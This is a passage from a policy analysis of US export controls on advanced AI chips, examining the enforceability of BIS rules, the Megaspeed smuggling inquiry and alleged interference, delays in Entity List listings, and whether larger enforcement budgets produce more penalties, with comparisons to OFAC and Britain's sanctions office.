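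DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have totaled 2.7 times the threshold of 12 million TPP, so the rule would probably cover a rented cluster for training a model like V3. The rule is less suited to stopping companies from running models they have already trained. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS adds up computing power across several sites only if they are "linked", meaning networked into one system. A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 H800-class chips at each of ten unconnected sites without triggering the requirement. Training one model across such sites would be difficult, but each could serve users on its own. SemiAnalysis similarly expects Chinese developers to train models at home and run them abroad.

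Another possible gap is the exemption for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The same chip can rank videos and later train a language model, so whether the data centre needs a licence may depend on what the customer is using the chips for.

The licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries is simpler, because it depends mainly on where the chips are going. Smugglers can move to a sixth country, but the Commerce Secretary can extend the requirement to it after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Each addition gives the licensing division, whose staff barely grew between 2013 and 2024, more applications to review.

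### What makes a rule enforceable

BIS put both controls in one document, yet the licence requirement for five countries should be much easier to enforce than the one for remote access. To check whether a server went to Malaysia, an inspector can start with shipping records. Comparatively few companies make or export advanced AI chips in large numbers, and each of them can tell when a sale needs a licence. The exempt American companies must file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*), which officials can compare with what they find. The remote-access requirement can bind any data centre operator in the world that holds the chips. To find a breach, officials have to learn who the customers are, who owns them and how much computing power they use.

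| Control | Who must comply | Fact that decides | Where officials can check it | Must BIS prove knowledge for a fine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip thresholds, 2022 and 2023 | Chip makers and exporters | Chip's specification, destination | Laboratory test, shipping records | No |
| Foundry rule, January 2025 | Chip factories and packagers | Transistor count, memory, designer | The chip itself, factory's records | No |
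| Affiliates Rule, suspended | Every exporter | Who owns the buyer | Company registers, often incomplete | No |
| Five-country licence, November 2026 | Chip and server exporters | Destination, buyer's parent | Shipping records, company registers | No |
| Remote access, November 2026 | Exporters, data centre operators | Who uses the chips, and how much | Data centre's own records | Yes |

The foundry rule comes closest to a model of enforceable drafting. Foundries make chips to other companies' designs, and only a handful in the world can make advanced AI chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), they must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. They can do this by showing, for example, that the finished chip contains no high-bandwidth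 memory and has fewer than 35 billion transistors, a limit that ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* gives for exports completed in 2027. An official can check both facts on a single chip without knowing the customer's intentions. The duty is also clear, because a foundry that cannot prove its case must treat the chip as controlled.

The last column of the table matters most when a seller was careless or chose not to ask questions. BIS can generally fine an exporter without proving intent. In February 2026, Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million for unlicensed shipments. BIS found that the firm's compliance staff had applied the wrong legal test, but still imposed the maximum penalty.

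BIS has to show more when a rule depends on "knowledge". The regulations define the term broadly, to include awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. This standard can work when the seller has left evidence. BIS alleged that Cadence, a chip-design software company, had "reason to know" that a customer was an alias of a Chinese military university on the Entity List. Some exports to a related entity continued after Cadence's lawyers noticed the warning signs, according to Miller & Chevalier, and the company faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million. A data centre operator that never asks who its customers are leaves much less evidence. BIS has tried to prevent this by requiring data centres to investigate their customers. Officials can detect a breach of that duty if they can inspect the operator's files.

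### Complexity against redesign

Chip companies and their lawyers object that BIS changes complicated rules so often that honest firms cannot keep up. Part of the October 2022 rule took effect the day BIS released it, more than three months before the Semiconductor Industry Association filed *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023). The November 2026 rule, which Johnson reports is 132 pages long, also took effect before comments were due, by two months. Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* points out that the Affiliates Rule was hard to follow for any business without ownership data on listed companies.

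In 2020 BIS extended its controls to some goods that foreign factories make with American technology and sell to the Chinese company Huawei. Two German subsidiaries of the engineering company Bosch kept selling Huawei sensors and software. BIS found that Bosch's small American compliance team "did not have sufficient expertise or resources" to deal with the change. Bosch reported the sales itself, and in June 2026 BIS fined it about $36 million.

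The Applied Materials case is weaker evidence for the objection. The company moved assembly and testing to South Korea to avoid losing business after BIS put a customer on the Entity List. It was looking for a lawful way around the rule but misjudged what the rule allowed.

Complex rules burden enforcement agencies as well as businesses. A rule's length makes no difference to a smuggler with forged papers, but a confused manufacturer makes mistakes that agents then have to investigate. If BIS has enough staff to close 60 cases a year and 30 of them involve honest errors, half its capacity goes to firms that a clearer rule would have kept within the law.

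Defenders of broad and changeable rules can point to the A800. BIS set a numerical limit, and within weeks Nvidia had a chip just below it. The 2023 revision was more careful and set more limits, but the H20 met those too. An engineer can design a chip to a published limit, but has much more trouble designing one to a standard such as "significant military value", or to a limit that BIS may lower without notice. The government acted faster by writing to Nvidia in April 2025 than it could have by revising the general rule, but the licence requirement in such a letter binds only the company that receives it.

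The history suggests a partial solution, because the problems came from different parts of the rules. Nvidia exploited the performance limits, which were simple. The worst confusion was about whether a requirement was in force and whom it covered, and much of it arose because BIS left the Diffusion Rule in the regulations for 18 months after abandoning it. BIS could change the performance limits every year, on a schedule that firms expect, while keeping the definitions of buyer and destination stable. Chip makers would still design chips to each new limit, but they would have about a year to sell them, compared with 17 months for the H20. That would weaken their incentive, since designing a chip takes time and money.

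Better drafting alone would not have closed every gap. BIS had known since at least 2009 that its rules did not cover rented computing power, and it needed no new technical insight to change them. It wrote the Affiliates Rule, then suspended it for the trade agreement with China.

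## The case that willingness to act decides

Senior officials had decided not to use the Affiliates Rule, so neither a bigger budget nor better drafting would have saved it. Some critics think decisions like this explain much of the leakage. They say officials often know, or have good reason to suspect, which firms are breaking the rules, but hold back because a powerful company objects or the White House wants a deal.

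In the leakage model, unwillingness to act is a low value of *a*, the share of detected violations on which officials act. In the deterrence example from the capacity argument, BIS closed 60 cases a year against 500 violations, and the resulting odds of 12 percent were just enough to deter the reseller. If senior officials stop half of those cases, the odds fall to 6 percent, the same as if violations had doubled, and the reseller breaks the law. To get the odds back above 10 percent by hiring alone, BIS would need enough staff for more than 100 cases, because half would still be stopped. That is about two-thirds more staff than it had, whereas officials could restore the original odds without any hiring by letting the cases proceed.

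Evidence about willingness to act is harder to find than evidence about budgets. Agencies publish their staffing levels but not the cases they dropped, so most accounts of dropped cases come from officials speaking anonymously to reporters.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

The best-documented dispute concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. According to trade records cited in YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026), it bought at least $4.8 billion of Nvidia-based equipment from June 2024 to February 2026. American investigators suspected it of passing chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it.

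The Department of Justice (2026) published the official account, a joint statement with Commerce, on 17 November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after detecting suspicious activity through its own monitoring. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement gives no date or reason for the handover.

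Unnamed officials have described what happened in the months after the visit. In the summer of 2025 Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to ask whether the bureau was involved in Singapore's detention of a Megaspeed executive. In the following weeks BIS staff had to route every request concerning Nvidia through Kessler. Both details come from Bloomberg's reporting, which Raw Story's *'This stinks to high heavens'* (2026) summarises. YAC News adds that investigators were ordered not to name Megaspeed in external communications, and that Commerce has not identified who gave the instruction about Nvidia.

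In August Teter emailed the agents on the case to ask about the inquiry and told them that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The email alarmed the agents, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). Investigators often talk to companies about matters that involve them, but here the company's lawyer was invoking their superior's name. Some of the agents thought that Kessler's dealings with Nvidia broke procedure and might taint the case. According to people familiar with the matter, the government moved the case to the Justice Department to avoid that risk.

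Commerce disputes the suggestion of interference. An unnamed Commerce official said that BIS staff declined to meet Teter and forwarded his emails, and that within hours Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) reports this account and marks the claims that rest on anonymous sources. A Commerce official also denied that Kessler had directed the agents to share information with Nvidia. Nvidia says Teter wanted to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments. Megaspeed has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, according to a Taiwanese report by 黃 (2026), *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*.

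YAC News points out that the order of events does not prove that Teter's call led to the restrictions. Nor does it prove that the restrictions changed any decision in the case. A manager might sensibly want one person to handle contact with a supplier that is also a source of evidence, but Kessler was an odd choice because Nvidia's lawyer was already calling him. The move to Justice can be read as a sign of determination, since prosecutors can seek prison sentences and BIS cannot, but it still delayed the case. Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance".

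BIS also had a faster remedy than prosecution, and its delay in using it is better evidence for the willingness view than the emails. Prosecutors would have to prove a wilful breach, whereas an Entity List entry needed only a reasonable belief that Megaspeed posed a significant risk. BIS announced the listing on 23 November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*), 17 months after its agents visited the company. The rule covers Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. It cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not allege that any took place (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*). Since June 2025, Nvidia's "no sell" list had bound only Nvidia, whereas an Entity List entry would have bound every seller of American-controlled goods.

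Investigators sometimes delay a listing to avoid warning a suspect, but that reason was weak here. Megaspeed had known about the inquiry since June 2025, when agents interviewed its chief executive, and the public had known since October, according to Reuters' *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang got entangled in a spy scandal* (2026). BIS may have obtained new evidence in the autumn of 2026, but the change outsiders could see was two weeks of damaging headlines.

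Responsibility for the delay is in dispute within the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not listing Megaspeed sooner, saying "Commerce has the pen". President Trump said of Lutnick's role, "He might have delayed it." Legally, the decision belongs to the End-User Review Committee, whose members come from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury. The committee adds firms by majority vote, so the other departments could in principle have outvoted Commerce, but Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the rule.

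### Reports of other stalled cases

Former Commerce officials allege a pattern that extends beyond Megaspeed. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), published on 16 November, reported their complaints of "micromanaging" and of failures to act on evidence of smuggling. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), published on 3 December, alleged that dozens of investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China had almost stopped in 2025, and that frustrated investigators had begun taking their cases to the FBI.

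CBS relied on four people familiar with BIS's enforcement arm. One said there had been "50 or 60" investigations involving Nvidia chips and other companies, which officials "macheted down" after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. A former official said that "cases died inside Commerce". Another source claimed that Teter and Kessler spoke several times a day. As an example of a case that had moved, a former law enforcement official said Commerce investigators had been the first to look into Super Micro Computer, a server maker. The Justice Department later charged its co-founder with smuggling $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, which the co-founder denies. "You don't normally bring a partner in unless you are really stopped up," the former law enforcement official said.

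Lutnick's spokesman called any allegation of interference "completely false", and Lutnick has said he has "nothing to hide". A BIS spokesman, answering earlier questions about Megaspeed, said enforcement was at an all-time high. Neal (2026) reports in *Top Trump Goon Thrown to the Wolves by His Own Team* that the Republican-led Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena in case Lutnick does not appear at a public hearing on 17 December.

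These accounts deserve some weight because they come from several people and fit with what other newspapers have reported about the route through Kessler. But they are hard to check. The same officials may have spoken to more than one outlet, and people who have left an agency often think badly of those who run it. BIS cases usually take four to five years, so a case that looks dead to an agent may just be slow. With 23 cases for each agent, managers have to drop some, and an agent may mistake an ordinary decision about priorities for interference.

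Ordinary priority-setting would leave a different pattern in the files, however. A manager short of staff should drop the weakest cases first, whichever company made the goods. If the reports are right, officials reduced the number of cases about one company's products, after meeting that company, in an area the administration described as a priority. The Senate committee could test this by asking for a list of the 50 or 60 investigations, with the date each one closed or moved and the reason officials recorded at the time.

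### The Entity List slowdown

Listings are easier to count than dropped cases, because BIS has to publish each one. BIS added 463 parties to the Entity List in 2022 and 465 in 2023, but only 143 in 2025 by Miller & Chevalier's count. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Lutnick and Kessler on 29 July that BIS had made no additions since 9 October 2025. One of her questions mentions "four additions" in 2026, but this seems to be a slip, since she writes elsewhere in the letter that BIS had published four notices in the Federal Register that year.

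The letter also cites a June 2026 Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the United States was holding off on listing DeepSeek and more than 100 firms that officials had judged to be security risks. Warren writes in one passage that BIS refused to add the firms and in another, drawing on Politico, that the administration blocked BIS from adding them. If the bureau's leaders refused, a new under secretary could reverse the decision, but not if the order came from the White House.

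A lack of staff does not seem to fully explain the slowdown. BIS made its 465 additions in 2023 on a budget of $191 million, and it made none for more than nine months while its budget was as large or larger. The budget may not reflect staffing, because the Commerce Department as a whole has lost about 20 percent of its staff, according to the letter, and Warren had to ask how many had worked for BIS. Researching a foreign company takes skilled analysts, so losing even a few could slow the work. But a shortage of analysts would more likely produce a short list than an empty one. If the Reuters report is accurate, a shortage also cannot explain why BIS did not add firms that officials had already reviewed and flagged.

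Licensing also slowed, which weakens any claim that BIS's leaders simply favoured exporters. The average application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, and BIS processed 30,500 applications, about 20 percent below the 2019 to 2023 average. American companies complained that they were losing sales while they waited. Warren's letter cites reports that Kessler was holding applications back to review large numbers of documents himself. The Information, by contrast, reported that he had pressed staff to hurry the H200 approvals. These reports suggest that BIS's output depended heavily on what one official had time for and chose to prioritise.

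### Licences for China before 2025

Complaints about BIS's willingness to act predate its current leadership. In December 2023 Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released a report accusing BIS of too often putting business ahead of national security. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg quote its claims that in 2020 nearly 98 percent of control-list items sent to China went without a licence, and that when an exporter did need one, BIS "almost never denies it".

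The 98 percent figure reflects the rules more than officials' choices, because most of those items could lawfully go to China without a BIS decision. In the leakage model, they therefore belong in *u*. The low refusal rate comes closer to measuring willingness, but it is also imperfect. Exporters rarely apply when they expect a refusal, which raises the approval rate, and BIS may attach conditions to an approval that make the sale less risky. Defense, Energy and State also review applications, so a high approval rate partly reflects their recommendations. The report drew heavily on the work of Stephen Coonen, a former Defense Department official and a critic of BIS, according to WTTL's *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform*.

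The committee's majority staff traced the leniency to BIS's place inside the Commerce Department, whose purpose is to increase exports. They wanted disputed licences decided by a majority vote of the committee that handles them, where the Commerce chair now decides. They also wanted licences refused by default when a buyer in China seeks items that the United States controls on national security grounds. BIS can also send a letter telling a single company that it needs a licence, and the staff suggested that BIS might be using these letters to keep other departments from taking stronger action. The government later used the same method to stop H20 sales.

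McCaul's conclusion about money was almost the reverse of Kessler's. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, wanted more funds for enforcement, but McCaul said BIS had to reform itself before Congress provided them, because an unwilling agency would waste them. Yet in the same year BIS was adding hundreds of names to the Entity List. An agency can be strict about naming foreign firms while approving nearly every licence application, so a single judgement about its willingness to act would miss that difference.

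### Reasons for holding back

Officials can often defend restraint as a policy choice. BIS's mission covers foreign policy and economic aims as well as security, and a president may decide that access to Chinese rare earths matters more than a stricter rule on subsidiaries. In July 2025 the administration let Nvidia resume some chip sales to China in connection with talks on rare earths. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) asked why the administration was lifting controls it had imposed three months earlier. Bessent argued publicly that Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers already had an equivalent chip, so a ban would deny China little.

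A threat to list a company is also useful in a negotiation only until the company is listed. BIS made its last additions before the long gap on 9 October 2025, a month before the truce with China took effect, and the gap continued for months during the truce. That timing fits a diplomatic explanation reasonably well for firms based in China, such as DeepSeek, but less well for Megaspeed. BIS listed the Singapore company while the truce was still in force, so the truce evidently did not forbid the listing.

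Policy can change so fast that enforcement looks arbitrary. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China hours after the Justice Department had announced a crackdown on a network smuggling the same chips, according to a 12 December letter from senators published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). The two decisions are legally consistent, because a licence comes with conditions that a smuggler escapes. But a seller who sees a banned product permitted may conclude that the government does not consider its sale very harmful.

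It matters whether officials hold back openly. When BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, it published a notice, so exporters, reporters and Congress could see what it had given up and for how long. When officials let a case lapse, the rule stays on the books, and honest sellers who keep obeying it lose business to less honest competitors. Open restraint raises *u*, while quiet restraint lowers *a*. The leakage may be the same, but voters and legislators can judge whether the bargain was a good one only when the restraint is open.

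The administration also cites its enforcement record in its defence. Commerce and Justice point to 17 defendants in six investigations into semiconductor smuggling, and to penalties 18 times those imposed under President Biden. The prosecutions are evidence of resolve, but the six investigations may include the Super Micro case, which the former official cited as one that Commerce's own investigators had to take elsewhere. Penalties are weaker evidence about new cases, because they mostly reflect investigations that began years before. An agency could collect record fines on old cases while it neglected new ones, and its penalty totals would not fall until about 2029 or 2030.

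### Is willingness a form of capacity?

Supporters of the capacity view can reply that "will" is a name for resources they had not listed, such as senior officials' time, legal protection for staff and independence from the companies under investigation. A useful test is whether money would solve the problem, and the answer differs for each of these three examples.

Leadership time is scarce. If every request about Nvidia has to go through an under secretary who also reviews licence applications and oversees tariff investigations, 290 new agents will only lengthen his queue. More money won't give him more time, but delegating will, and it requires no extra funding. When a leader insists on deciding everything, the resulting delay is a choice, even if it looks like overwork.

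Legal protection and independence cost little compared with hiring agents, but somebody with authority has to want them. An agent whose case stalls can complain to the inspector general or take the lead to the FBI, as CBS's sources describe. Going to another agency works only when that agency has jurisdiction and spare staff. Simple rules could make this less necessary. Commerce could log every contact between a senior appointee and a company involved in an open case, and require a written reason from any official who orders agents to pause one. Those records would protect agents from pressure and appointees from false accusations, and they would provide the first real data on *a*.

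Independence is harder to secure, because appointees bring their own connections. In *Corporate Capture at Commerce* (2026), Zach Everson and Douglas Pasternak of the advocacy group Public Citizen reviewed 112 financial disclosures and found apparent conflicts of interest among more than one in four of President Trump's senior Commerce appointees. The report covers the whole department, not just BIS, and an apparent conflict does not show that anyone acted on it. Congress could deal with the problem McCaul's staff described by moving BIS out of a department that promotes exports. But a president could still trade a rule away, because BIS would answer to the president anywhere in the executive branch.

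Willingness to act depends partly on institutions that Congress can build and partly on political choices that no appropriation can change. Willingness and capacity also affect each other, which makes them hard to measure separately. Overloaded agents bring their superiors cases with little evidence, and a cautious superior may reasonably decline to act on them. Agents who expect their cases to be dropped have little reason to open new ones, and the best of them can find other jobs. A budget request that counts only vacancies would treat those departures as a staff shortage, even though unwillingness to act helped cause them.

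## Whether more money and staff improve enforcement

If enforcement capacity decides whether controls work, enforcement should improve after an agency gains money and staff and worsen after it loses them. BIS is a useful test because its budget, staff and results have all changed since 2024. The order of those changes doesn't fit the capacity view well. Penalties jumped in 2025, when the budget was flat and many employees left, and the new money came in early 2026.

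### Where the $324 million came from

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 reports about $324 million in penalties in calendar 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. BIS calls this an 18-fold increase, although the rounded figures work out to about 20-fold. Of the 2025 total, $108 million was civil penalties, which BIS imposes itself. The other $216 million was criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution, which courts order in cases that BIS agents worked on.

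BIS itemises its cases only by fiscal year. In the year from October 2024 to September 2025, two cases made up 89 percent of the money.

| Cases completed in fiscal 2025 | Penalties | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence, civil penalty | $95.3m | 34% |
| Cadence, criminal fine | $78.5m | 28% |
| Hansen Helicopters and its owner | $75.3m | 27% |
| All other cases | $29.7m | 11% |
| Total | $278.8m | 100% |

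None of the listed counts in the Hansen case is an export offence. A court convicted the company and its owner of aircraft fraud, and the owner also of employing uncertified mechanics and pilots and of laundering money. BIS presumably took part because helicopter parts had gone to the Philippines. The Cadence figures overlap, because BIS suspended half the civil penalty until the company paid the criminal one. Miller & Chevalier put Cadence's combined penalties and forfeitures at $140 million, well below the two entries' total of $174 million.

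Both matters ended in the summer of 2025, so they also account for about three-quarters of the calendar-year total. The remaining $75 million is still nearly five times the 2024 total. But about $50 million of that is not in the fiscal-year list, either because the cases closed in the last three months of 2025 or because the two totals were counted differently.

The big cases also began years ago. BIS subpoenaed Cadence in February 2021 and settled with it in July 2025. Federal prosecutors subpoenaed Applied Materials about its shipments to China in August 2022, and the company's $252 million settlement came in February 2026, too late to count towards the $324 million. Kharon (2026), a research firm that covers sanctions and export controls, traces the run of chip-related penalties in early 2026 to long-running investigations. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that the year's civil penalties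 were already double those of 2025. The Applied Materials and Bosch penalties, $288 million together, more than account for the increase, and Bosch had reported its own violations. If the agency's size helped produce these cases, it was the size of BIS in 2021 and 2022, when it had less money than it has now.

Comparisons of annual penalties depend as much on the baseline as on the cases. In April 2023 BIS fined Seagate, a hard drive maker, $300 million for selling to Huawei, nearly as much as all civil and criminal penalties in 2025. BIS had a $191 million budget in each year from 2023 to 2025, but its penalties fell from more than $300 million to $16 million, then rose to $324 million. Because penalties varied so much on a constant budget, they are weak evidence of what a bigger budget would achieve. A CSIS analysis found that recent fines had tripled compared with a multi-year average,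 according to Newsroom America. That comparison is more sensible than one with a single year of low penalties.

It helps to split a penalty total into its parts:

penalties = violations × share detected × share acted on × average penalty

More investigators should raise the second term, but all the others can change without more investigators. Indictments in BIS cases rose 45 percent, from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025. If the number of completed cases had grown at the same rate, the average penalty would have had to rise about 14-fold to produce the new total. Nearly all of the increase in the total would then come from larger cases, which BIS could have completed without adding agents.

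BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, 22 percent more than in 2023, on an unchanged budget. The increase suggests that BIS either had spare capacity or moved staff from other work. Only 54 of the checks took place before BIS decided on a licence, when officials can still stop a sale. The other 1,786 were visits to goods that had already shipped.

The totals also cover everything BIS polices, not only chips. Of the 63 convictions it lists for fiscal 2025, 28 concerned guns, gun parts or ammunition, mostly bound for elsewhere in the Americas, and none concerned AI chips. A larger BIS budget could double the number of gun convictions without affecting chip smuggling.

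### Slower licences and missing staff

The evidence on licensing supports the capacity view less than it first appears to. BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in 2023, 60 days in 2024 and 62 days in 2025. It lost about a fifth of its staff over this period, and Senator Warren linked the losses to the delays in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee published in July 2026. But the departures began in 2025, so they cannot explain the 22-day increase in 2024, when President Biden was in office. Years of rising applications and a licensing division that never grew may explain that increase.

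The average also leaves out pending applications, however long they have waited, because an application counts only once BIS has finished with it. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg investigation reprinted by Transport Topics, cites industry data showing that chip companies waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to ship to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain. It also reports a months-long pause in licence processing that began soon after the administration took office.

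BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, 20 percent fewer than in 2023 and, according to Bloomberg's sources, about 25 percent fewer than in 2024. A person familiar with BIS's operations gave two other causes for the drop: companies filed 15 percent fewer applications, and the government shut down for 43 days. If licensing had stopped entirely during the shutdown, BIS would have lost 12 percent of the year, and the two causes together would explain the whole 25 percent. But BIS wrote only that the shutdown slowed its reviews, and some exporters may have stopped applying because the wait was so long. That leaves some of the drop to be explained by the pause and the missing staff, though nobody outside BIS can say how much.

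People often mix up three different figures near 20 percent. The one in Warren's letter comes from GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026), which covers the whole Commerce Department and gives no number for BIS. In 2025, 9,521 people left the department, equal to 21 percent of its workforce, but it also hired, so its headcount fell by 14 percent, from 48,804 to 42,084. Bloomberg's figure is turnover among BIS's rulemaking and licensing staff. Its reporters went through LinkedIn profiles and found that almost a fifth of the 218 people in that division had left. The third figure, the net loss across all of BIS, matters most for capacity. According to the government's personnel office, BIS employed 101 fewer people than in 2024, a drop of 19 percent.

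About half of the roughly 85 people in the office that polices foreign technology in American supply chains had left. Together with the licensing departures, that accounts for a little over 80 people. Even if BIS replaced none of them, about 20 of the missing 101 must be from other parts of the bureau, probably including the enforcement unit. So BIS seems to have imposed its record of penalties with slightly fewer enforcement staff than before.

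Headcount also doesn't measure the loss of experienced staff. Of the 12 most senior posts in the licensing division, ten changed hands after the start of 2025, some of them twice. At least 15 licensing officers left, as did the director responsible for semiconductor licences. An office that handled relations with allies and the controls on Russia was empty. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, stress the loss of expertise and institutional memory. New hires add to headcount long before they can judge whether a chip design falls under a control. The person familiar with BIS's operations, however, said many of those who left were disgruntled employees who did not want to change how they worked.

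Hiring more staff would not have removed all of the delay. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. BIS handles about 120 applications each working day, so spending two minutes on each would take him four hours a day. The person familiar with operations acknowledged that the administration had taken more control but denied that this caused a backlog.

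Policy changed some results without any change in staff. By BIS's count, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for sales to companies on the Entity List, most of them for Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. From April to December 2025 BIS granted 16, a fall of more than 90 percent even allowing for the shorter period. BIS did this by refusing licences, which takes no more staff than approving them.

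### Help for exporters

Exporters do far more screening than the government could, because every sale passes through a company before it reaches an official, yet most debate about BIS's capacity is about agents. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says* reports that Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement under President Biden, said BIS "can't succeed by end-use checks and investigations alone" and needed firms to invest in compliance. On this view, the staff who answer questions, run training and write guidance are part of enforcement capacity, because they prevent violations that agents would otherwise have to find.

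BIS's outreach to industry declined while penalties grew. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that government training and outreach have slowed, and Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026) finds that BIS is engaging less with industry as it concentrates on enforcement. Miller & Chevalier also noted a decline in public engagement and linked it to staff turnover and the shutdown, among other factors. The new money is unlikely to reverse this decline soon. Congress raised BIS's budget by 23 percent for fiscal 2026, but most of the increase was for enforcement posts, and Sheppard Mullin found nothing in the 2027 request about building up licensing, outreach or guidance. However, the Commerce Department (2026) told Congress in February that the extra staff would allow more outreach to business.

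However, BIS's exporter services office answered 35,516 telephone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, about 15 percent more than the year before. Supporters of the administration can fairly say that BIS was helping more individual exporters than ever. But the increase could also reflect confusion over the abandoned Diffusion Rule, since companies that can't find an answer in published guidance will call or email. Publishing an answer would help every company with the same question instead of only the one that asked.

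Of the large violations, Bosch's is the one that more help would most likely have prevented, because its compliance team lacked the expertise it needed and the company reported the violation voluntarily. Applied Materials is harder to judge. Its staff had borrowed a test that import officials use, and one question to BIS might have corrected them, but a firm that is trying to keep a restricted customer may prefer not to ask. In the Cadence case, a seminar would have added little to what the company's own lawyers already knew.

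Slow licensing can lead to violations, because a long wait makes lawful sales less valuable and so raises the gain from selling without a licence. Kharon describes a supplier to SMIC that did not want to wait for a licence for its large volume of sales. If such cases are common, a licensing officer who clears routine applications quickly may deter as many violations as an enforcement agent does. BIS's budgets have favoured agents over licensing officers for more than a decade.

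### OFAC and its British counterpart

Financial sanctions offer a longer record. A 2020 GAO review found that OFAC's budget rose 58 percent after inflation between fiscal 2014 and 2019, from $29.7 million to $46.8 million. Congress also authorised more posts, from 173 at the start of fiscal 2014 to 259 at the start of 2020, but OFAC could not fill them all. Vacancies rose from 10 to 55, so the number of staff grew only from 163 to 204, or 25 percent.

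Treasury officials blamed OFAC's vacancies on slow security clearances, higher pay in the private sector, and competition from agencies that could legally skip parts of the normal hiring process. Vacancies were worse at the State Department's sanctions office, where authorised posts had just risen to 21 and more than half were empty. If Congress funds the hundreds of enforcement posts in BIS's 2027 request, BIS will compete for similar people, and OFAC's experience suggests that the new staff will arrive well after the money.

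OFAC also put most of its additional posts into targeting, the work of deciding whom to sanction. At the start of fiscal 2020, it had only 18 enforcement officer posts, three of them vacant, and 62 posts for investigators who build cases for new listings. Each new listing makes more work for everyone else, because it adds a name that banks must screen for and that violators may try to deal with. Treasury's use of sanctions had grown 933 percent since 2001, according to a 2021 news report in The Columbian, *Treasury says it needs to modernize its economic sanctions*. An agency can therefore double in size and still have fewer enforcement staff per sanctioned party than before.

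OFAC's annual fines have not tracked its growth. They were about $1.2 billion in 2014, $22 million in 2016, $1.3 billion in 2019 and $24 million in 2020. Two banks, Standard Chartered and UniCredit, paid nearly all of the 2019 total. The Atlantic Council's *Financial Sanctions and Economic Coercion United States and Canada* argues that OFAC enforcement urgently needs more money and more skilled staff, including people with legal or prosecutorial experience. That may well be right, but it can't be confirmed from the fines.

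Britain's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation, a unit of the British Treasury that does roughly what OFAC does, grew much faster. It had a few dozen staff before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and more than 100 within about a year. Its largest fine up to that point, £20.5 million on Standard Chartered, dated from 2020, when the office was small. With its new staff in place, it imposed no fines in 2023 and only one in 2024, of £15,000 on a concierge company. Larger fines followed in 2025, starting with £465,000 for the former Moscow office of the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills.

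The enforcement record fits two explanations. A critic of the capacity view could take 2023 and 2024 as proof that doubling an agency achieves nothing. A supporter would answer that new investigators need training and cases take years, so the first results were due in about 2025, and they came then. Two other changes in 2022 make the record harder to interpret. Reports of suspected breaches roughly tripled as Britain sanctioned large parts of the Russian economy, and in June Parliament removed the office's duty to prove that a company knew, or had reason to suspect, that it was breaking sanctions. If fines keep rising, the easier legal standard, which is a matter of rule design, will be part of the reason.

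| Agency | Growth in means | Penalties afterwards | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, 2024 to 2025 | None, and a net loss of 101 people | $16m to $324m | Two old matters ended, leadership changed |
| BIS, 2026 | Budget up 23% | $288m from two companies by July | Both cases predate the money |
| OFAC, 2014 to 2019 | Budget up 58%, staff up about 25% | Between $22m and $1.3bn a year, no trend | Many more sanctions to enforce |
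| British office, 2022 to 2025 | Staff more than doubled | None in 2023, £15,000 in 2024, more in 2025 | More reports, lower standard of proof |

### What researchers have measured

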